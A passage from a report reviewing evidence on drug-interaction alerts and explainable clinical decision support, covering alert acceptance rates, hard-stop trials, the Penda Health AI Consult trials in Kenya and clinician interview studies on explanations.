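| Moderately severe | 10% | 29% |
| All | 10% | 29% |

At the tiered hospital, the most severe alerts were hard stops, so the software would not let the order through. Their 100% acceptance rate is therefore not evidence that doctors heeded the label. The moderately severe alerts make a fairer comparison. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide summarising the results, suggests that acceptance was higher at the tiered hospital because fewer alerts interrupted doctors there. If so, the difference would not be an effect of the label. The two hospitals also had different doctors and patients.

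A change at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston comes closer to separating the effect of the severity label from the effect of blocking the order. Until May 2015, the hospital's outpatient software used hard stops for the most severe drug interactions. Alerts for medium ones interrupted the doctor, who could continue after giving a reason, and alerts for the mildest appeared without interrupting. The hospital then moved to a commercial record system in which all three tiers interrupted the doctor, who could override any of them, and only colour, icon and wording distinguished the tiers.

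| Alerts that doctors accepted | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% (hard stop) | 8.4% |
| Medium | 29.3% | 7.5% |

Once the block was removed, doctors accepted the most severe alerts barely more often than the medium ones. The tiers contained different drug pairs, so this comparison doesn't isolate the label's effect, but a strong effect should have produced a wider gap.

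Several other things changed at the same time. Interruptions rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders. They now came when the doctor signed her orders, after she had done most of the work, and she could dismiss a whole batch with one click. The new database also flagged many more drug pairs, but that doesn't fully explain the fall in acceptance, because acceptance also fell for identical pairs, such as warfarin and the antibiotic ciprofloxacin (from 31.7% to 17.9%).

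The hospital later switched off the mildest tier of alerts, which halved the number of interruptions and slightly raised acceptance of the most severe alerts, from 9.1% to 12.7%.

Severity also makes little difference to how often clinicians override allergy alerts. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, they overrode 98.5% of alerts about life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the rest.

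*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 123,914 prescriptions that a rule-based system had flagged at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital. This Shanghai study found very large differences between tiers, but the tier also determined what the doctor had to do.

| Tier | What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions stopped |
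|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 96.91% |

In the middle tier, doctors could refuse an alert by typing a reason, but they still gave way more than half the time. Having to type a reason may have made them think again, or they may have found it quicker to change the prescription. The kind of problem also mattered. Doctors withdrew 67.8% of prescriptions flagged for the dose or frequency, which is easy to correct, but only 1.7% of those flagged for an unsuitable indication, where agreeing would often mean giving up the drug.

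The overall rate can also shift with the mix of problems flagged. In April 2024, pharmacists revised the dose rule for a children's nasal spray. The system had been flagging a handful of prescriptions for the spray each month, but in May it flagged more than 3,000. Over the year, doctors withdrew 85% of the flagged spray prescriptions. The hospital's overall success rate jumped after the revision, though the system presented its reasons the same way as before.

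### A hard stop for warfarin

One randomised trial tested a near-total block on ordering warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole together, the combination in this report's running example. Researchers at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia assigned 1,981 clinicians either to usual practice or to an alert that made the combination very hard to order. They counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the near-total block group, compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the usual-practice group.

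The trial ended early, after about six months. Two patients who needed the antibiotic had received it late, and so had two who needed warfarin. According to Penn Medicine, none of the four came to harm, but the university's review board halted the study.

The warning about this pair is sound, but enforcing it delayed necessary treatment in these four cases. A block raises acceptance of both right and wrong advice because clinicians cannot refuse it. In the terms used for the experiments, it increases reliance on correct advice but reduces self-reliance.

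### Sending fewer alerts

Hospitals can instead try to show only the alerts that matter to their patients. In a trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, researchers limited interaction alerts to combinations considered high-risk in that setting. The units adopted the new alerts at different times, in random order. *Computerised decision support alerts for high risk drug combinations* reports that the number of high-risk combinations given to patients, relative to all the drugs they received, fell by 12%. Four of the units had not used interaction alerts before, so part of the fall may have come from introducing alerts there rather than from removing unimportant ones in the other five. The trial measured exposure to risky combinations, not injuries.

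A patient's own history can also help filter alerts. The allergy study identified false alarms using records showing that a patient had tolerated a drug. The same approach would be riskier for the woman on warfarin, because she could take both drugs once without bleeding and still bleed the next time.

Another option is to send alerts to a pharmacist first. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System*, published in September 2026, describes software that does this. Between 14% and 57% of its alerts were correct, depending on the test. That many incorrect alerts would be tiresome for a doctor in mid-consultation but are manageable for a pharmacist whose job is to review prescriptions. The paper cites an earlier system in which pharmacists' filtering raised the share of correct alerts from 20.1% to 71%. A pharmacist working through a list also has more time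 than the doctor to read a rule trace.

### What pooled trials can show

Changing prescriptions is only worthwhile if patients benefit. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30 years of research and found eight studies that compared care with and without interaction alerts. The studies included 43,413 patients in all, and seven of the eight were randomised.

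Alerts roughly doubled the odds that a clinician would change a prescription (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 4.27). The harms they were meant to prevent did not fall significantly (0.86, 0.56 to 1.34). Deaths were rare but more frequent with alerts (0.14% compared with 0.07%), a difference that could be due to chance. The intervals are wide enough to allow for a real benefit or some harm.

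These studies compared having alerts with having none, so they don't show what an explanation adds. To find out which features matter, reviewers sometimes compare successful systems with unsuccessful ones across many trials. This method works poorly for explanations, as a hypothetical set of 24 trials shows. A trial counts as a success here if the system improved care.

| | Systems that gave reasons | Systems that gave none |
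|---|---|---|
| Advice appeared automatically | 6 of 9 succeeded | 2 of 3 succeeded |
| Clinician had to look for the advice | 1 of 3 succeeded | 3 of 9 succeeded |
| All trials | 7 of 12 (58%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |

Giving reasons made no difference among systems that presented their advice automatically, or among those that did not. With or without reasons, two-thirds of the automatic systems succeeded, as did a third of the others. The systems that gave reasons did better overall only because more of them were automatic.

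Reviewers can correct for a feature like this only if the trial reports mention it. Some features go unreported, such as whether a respected colleague helped to design the system. Teams that take the trouble to explain their advice are probably careful about other things too. A single trial often changes a dozen features at once, so even 100 trials may contain few useful comparisons, and the eight studies that Holbrook and colleagues found are far too few.

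### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

The largest recent trials of labelled advice come from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Penda had earlier built decision trees into its record system that gave reminders about some common conditions, but it was hard to write rules that covered the variety of problems patients brought.

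Its newer tool, AI Consult, uses a language model instead. It reads the notes as the clinician types them and responds without being asked. A green signal means it has found no problem, yellow means a minor problem, and red means a critical one. The clinician can read the written feedback, copy parts of it into the notes or ignore it.

The 2025 study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Citizen Digital's *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds* reports that clinicians were assigned at random to work with or without the tool. Those with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These are relative reductions, so a group that would have made 100 diagnostic errors without the tool made 84 with it.

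A second randomised trial measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to use the record system with or without AI Consult, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Researchers telephoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, and physicians who did not know each patient's group decided whether treatment had failed. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis.

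Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI Consult group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval, 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because the mix of clinics differed between the two groups. One clinic supplied 585 patients to the control group and 90 to the AI Consult group, while another supplied 401 to the control group and 1,088 to the AI Consult group. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

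Some benefits would also take longer than two weeks to appear. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist confirmed and began treating. If she had sent the child home, the consequences might not have shown up by day 14.

The clearest improvement was in the notes. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and gave higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans recorded with AI Consult. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) presents this as better decision-making. Decisions may have improved, but clinicians could copy the tool's text into the record, so the notes may have improved more than the care. The trial found no difference in whether feverish patients received the right antibiotics or in how clinicians managed high blood pressure. Spending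 on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient.

Agweyu and colleagues also had experts judge both the advice and the response to it, a step most studies of alerts omit. They examined 1,000 red alerts.

| Experts' rating of the advice | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
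| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's choice justified in only 284 cases and unjustified in the other 716. Only 82 alerts were rated below "mostly appropriate", so at least 634 of the unjustified choices involved advice that was mostly or definitely appropriate. The main failing was therefore probably that clinicians used too little of the good advice, as the dermatologists did in the experiment described earlier. Wrong advice was too rare to judge from these totals how well clinicians resisted it.

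A red label was evidently not enough to make most clinicians follow the advice in full. The label's own effect, if any, is unknown, because everyone with the tool saw both the colours and the written feedback, and the control group saw neither.

### Varying only what the alert shows

To isolate the effect of an explanation in practice, researchers would have to give all clinicians the same advice and randomise only whether they see the reasons for it. No published field trial appears to have done this with a rule trace, a graph path, a citation or a confidence value.

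The nearest trial is a six-month study of 1,029 outpatient physicians, which Horn and Hansten discuss in *Prescriber response to drug drug interaction alerts in high risk patients*. All the physicians received alerts about drug combinations that can raise blood potassium, in extreme cases enough to stop the heart. For half of them, the alerts also showed the patient's latest potassium level and creatinine, a marker of kidney function. The researchers classed patients as high-risk if either result was already raised.

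| Alerts that physicians followed | Ordinary alert | Alert with test results |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Other patients | 18.6% | 14.6% |

With test results added to the alerts, physicians followed significantly fewer alerts for patients who were not at high risk. They also followed slightly fewer for high-risk patients, though that drop could be due to chance. If the results had helped physicians tell the two groups apart, they would have followed more alerts for high-risk patients and fewer for the rest. Physicians may have been reassured by normal results, which would be reasonable, but not alarmed by abnormal ones. Or the longer alerts may have been easier to skip. It's not possible to tell from the rates alone, because they don't show which overrides were right.

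Horn and Hansten, both professors of pharmacy, conclude that supplying the information is not enough and that alerts about potentially fatal drug combinations should be more forceful, but the Philadelphia trial shows that more forceful alerts carry a risk.

The software warned about the drugs whatever the test results were, so the results did not, strictly speaking, explain the warnings. They were closer to the patient-specific facts that the FDA recommends showing. Even so, the finding is a reason to expect less from rule traces, which would also show relevant facts about the patient to a doctor who is about to sign an order.

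A hospital could run the missing trial with its existing software by showing half the doctors the warfarin card with its trace and the other half the same card without it. The researchers would need about 900 alerts in each group to detect a rise in acceptance from 15% to 20%, and more because decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar.

That would measure only whether doctors were persuaded. To learn whether they had become better at telling good alerts from bad, the researchers would need about 900 alerts per group that deserved action, and enough that did not. If one alert in eleven deserves action, they would have to collect nearly 20,000. A large health system could manage this, since the Harvard practices generated 24,849 alerts in three years. The main expense would be having experts judge many of those alerts without knowing which doctors had seen the trace.

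## What clinicians say in interviews and surveys

The claim that doctors want explanations from software goes back at least to *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981), which surveyed 146 physicians about computer programs that would act as consultants. Of the physicians, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing at Stanford, where Shortliffe had helped to build MYCIN. The other 61, who were Stanford faculty or affiliated local doctors, were 41% of those who received the questionnaire by post.

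The physicians rated 15 statements about what such a program should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). These are some of the results:

| Rank | The program should... | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain its decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| 2 | Be portable and available at any time | 1.14 |
| 3 | Display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| 13 | Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
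| 14 | Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| 15 | Become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

The ranking doesn't quite support Teach and Shortliffe's conclusion that physicians would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, even if it was impressively accurate. A doctor could care about accuracy more than anything else and still disagree that a program should never be wrong, because she thinks perfection is unrealistic. The survey also didn't have physicians choose between a program that explains its advice and a more accurate one that doesn't. Nearly half of them had no experience with computers, so they had to imagine what they would want.

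The survey's recommendations include making explanations "understandable and persuasive", although persuasion helps patients only when the advice is right.

More recently, researchers have shown clinicians example explanations and asked narrower questions. None of the studies below tested a rule trace or a graph path. Where clinicians saw "rules", software had computed them afterwards to explain a learned model.

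### When clinicians want a reason

Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 HIV care staff in South Carolina, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers, for *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*. The staff thought aloud while using a prototype that displayed a patient's risk of viral failure, when treatment no longer suppresses the virus. They mostly wanted an explanation when the system disagreed with them. One participant said they would click to see the reasons if the predicted risk seemed too high, but probably not if it matched their own impression.

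This saves time, but it doesn't catch mistakes that the clinician and the system share. Suppose the doctor also believes that the woman still takes warfarin. The warning seems right, so the doctor has no reason to open the trace and won't see that the warfarin entry is a copy from 2024. A designer could put the date on the card itself, so that the doctor sees it without opening the trace.

The HIV staff asked for dates too. The prototype numbered a patient's visits instead of dating them, which confused some participants. Staff also wanted to know when a patient's drug use had been recorded, since they may not ask about it at every visit. An explanation of how the model works would not have answered these requests for provenance.

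Clinicians' need for an explanation of a hospital alert seems to vary with the decision and the person making it. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Australia about software that predicts a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead. Six linked the need for an explanation to complexity. One nurse thought advice about which bed to use needed less explaining than a diagnosis of pneumonia that might be confused with another lung disease. Two mentioned experience, including a senior nurse who thought junior staff needed explanations more because they were still learning.

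Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter less as clinicians become familiar with a tool. That is plausible, but they interviewed people once about a prototype and did not follow them as they gained experience with it.

They also showed participants two sets of reasons for the same alert, computed by different methods. For one patient, only one method listed the vital sign that triggered the alert. Participants were not very concerned, because they would assess the patient anyway. Six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, which is close to London's view. However, all the alerts they saw were correct. If an alert had been false, an odd reason might have helped them notice the error.

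A doctor may depend more on the reasons given for a drug-interaction warning than on those given for a deterioration alert. Staff can check the alert at the bedside, but a doctor can't check the warning there because the harm hasn't happened yet.

### A quick overview, with detail on request

In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) showed 15 cardiovascular professionals in Germany, 12 of them cardiologists, three explanations of a model's prediction for one patient. The model predicted the risk that the patient's heart failure was about to get worse. The first explanation was a bar chart of SHAP scores for the blood results. The second was a counterfactual explanation, a table of three altered versions of the patient, each with a lower predicted risk. The third was a rule with two conditions that were enough to put the patient in the high-risk group.

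Twelve participants ranked the bar chart first, and ten ranked the rule last. The rule was quick to read, but ten participants found it too simple, and one complained that it only repeated what they already knew. Eight wanted a combination of explanations. One suggested showing the bar chart by default and the counterfactuals on a click, similar to the way MYCIN users could ask WHY repeatedly to get more explanation.

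Six participants at first mistook the three altered versions for measurements taken over time, which would make a hypothetical patient look like a real one who was improving. The researchers could correct this during the interviews, but a doctor reading the screen alone might never notice the mistake.

A larger comparison also favoured scores for each input. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, surveyed 39 nurses and physicians at two American academic health systems. Participants assessed five synthetic patients whom a neural network had flagged as likely to die or need intensive care within 24 hours. For each patient, they saw three explanations in random order: a feature attribution (a score for each input), a counterfactual and a rule. After seeing each explanation, they rated it from −2 to +2 and could revise their list of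 the five facts that mattered most to the patient's risk.

| Average response | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the predictions | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It improved my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes made to the list of facts | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Participants valued all three explanation types and rated attribution significantly higher than the other two on every measure. But the differences were only about a fifth of a point after adjustment. When participants rated each type again at the end, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer significant. Eighteen of the 39 participants wanted to see more than one type together. Thirty-two of 38 preferred a short version with a few important conditions to a full list.

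Neither model contained the rules that participants saw, so these results don't show that clinicians would dislike a rule trace. The preference for short lists is still a reason to hide a trace's less important conditions until the doctor asks to see them.

Some clinicians also want to know how certain a system is. Six of the 14 intensive-care staff asked to see the level of certainty or possible bias with a prediction. The psychologists interviewed for *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* found it helpful to see the model's uncertainty and the factors for and against each prediction, because they were used to ambiguous cases. They were willing to trust the model for screening patients before an interview, provided it flagged suicide risk, but not for riskier decisions.

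### What to do with the output

Clinicians often care more about what to do next than about how a model works. This was a main finding of *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know when a system's output applied and how much weight to give it against their own judgement. The experts were more concerned with technical details and performance measures.

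An earlier analysis of the same interviews, *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reported that clinicians wanted details of the training data, clinically meaningful measures of performance and specific warnings about misuse. The two findings are compatible, because a doctor who asks where the training data came from is trying to decide whether the output applies to her patient. Several of the FDA's recommendations have the same purpose.

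Some of the HIV staff hoped that an explanation would show them what to do. One said that if half of a patient's risk came from a lack of transport, they would fix that first. The prototype's explanations could not support such a decision because they scored only how much each fact had moved the model's prediction. A fact can help predict a risk without causing it, so changing it may not help the patient.

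Some participants in the German study noticed this problem in the counterfactuals. The model would predict a lower risk if the patient's haemoglobin were higher, and one cardiologist worried that a colleague might respond with a blood transfusion, which would be the wrong treatment. Rule 12 is safer in this respect because its author chose the action it recommends, so a doctor who reads "replace the order with amoxicillin" doesn't have to work out a treatment from a list of risk factors.

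Clinicians also look for their own explanations. One Dutch clinician described entering an age of 70 for an unusually fit 80-year-old to see how the predicted response to treatment changed. This shows whether age affects the output, much like the test of deleting the warfarin entry and rerunning Rule 12. Using the new prediction to choose a treatment is riskier, because nobody has tested whether fit 80-year-olds respond like the 70-year-olds in the model's data.

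### What a trust score measures

Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, examined 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from working AI models. They note that such evaluations mostly measure understanding, trust and performance, but that researchers have not agreed on how to define or measure them. The review by Strong and colleagues found that most researchers measure trust by self-report. But the questions differ. Brown and colleagues asked whether an explanation had increased trust in the predictions, while Wu and colleagues asked whether a system was trustworthy, so their scores are not comparable.

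The HIV staff rated the statement "This system is trustworthy" 3.88 out of 5 on average. The prototype was a set of fixed screens, and the researchers had told the staff that the risk levels were illustrations, not predictions for those patients. The score may reflect the screens' design or the participants' general attitude to AI, but it cannot reflect the system's accuracy.

A high trust score for a working system does not show that clinicians make better decisions with it. Clinicians might give 4 out of 5 both to a system that is right 95% of the time and to one that is right 60% of the time, though their trust would be well founded only in the first. Even for the better system, the score would not show whether they noticed its errors.

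Twelve of the 14 intensive-care staff linked trust to whether the software's output matched their own thinking. Clinicians might therefore rate a system that repeats their mistakes as more trustworthy than one that corrects them.

### Wanting explanations and using them

Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, asked 23 participants what they wanted and then recorded what they did. The participants decided whether to admit or discharge ten fictional patients who had both cancer and COVID-19. For the first five, they saw a machine-learning model's recommendation and risk score. For the other five, they also saw a SHAP chart and a plot comparing the patient with those in the training data.

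Beforehand, 20 of the 23 participants wanted to know which facts contributed to a recommendation, and 22 wanted to know how uncertain it was. But the explanations did not significantly change their satisfaction, trust or understanding. Eight felt less reassured with the explanations, and five felt more reassured.

The model wrongly recommended discharging two patients because it assessed only the severity of COVID-19, not complications of cancer treatment. Fifteen participants followed the wrong advice for the patient shown without an explanation, and 11 followed it for the patient shown with one. Because these were different patients, the explanation may not have caused the difference. A chart of the facts a model used also doesn't show dangers the model was never designed to assess.

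Participants' decision times suggested another problem:

| Median time per decision | Score only | Score and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | 48 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Went against it | 61 seconds | 84 seconds |

Wysocki and colleagues interpret this as a sign of confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence readily when it supports what one already thinks. If so, participants who agreed with the model were reassured by the explanation and moved on, while those who disagreed examined it. That would fit what the HIV staff said about when they would open an explanation.

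The evidence for confirmation bias is indirect. The explanations always came with the last five patients, so practice or boredom could also have made people faster, as the researchers acknowledge. The increase from 61 to 84 seconds could be due to chance. Participants gave no answer before seeing the recommendation, so some of the quick decisions may reflect automation bias, in which people who had no opinion yet accepted the advice.

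### Where self-report is reliable

Clinicians are the best source on what they need and why they don't use a system. The HIV staff pointed out that the prototype lacked information about housing and insurance, which they use to judge whether a patient will keep taking medication. One of the Dutch AI experts recalled doctors who refused to use any tool that required them to look something up in a second system. An alert log would show that these doctors hadn't used the tool, but not why.

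Self-report is less reliable for comprehension, because someone who has confidently misread a table will answer yes to the survey question "Did you understand this?" Interviewers can discover such misreadings by asking people to talk through an explanation, as happened with the counterfactuals in Germany.

What clinicians say is weakest as evidence of how much an explanation influenced them. In the study by Brown and colleagues, participants rated the influence of counterfactuals and rules not significantly above neutral, yet they had revised their lists after seeing both. Some of those revisions might have happened anyway, since the study had no comparison in which participants revised their lists without seeing an explanation. The eye-tracking and heart-attack experiments described earlier found similar mismatches between what people thought of an explanation and what they did.
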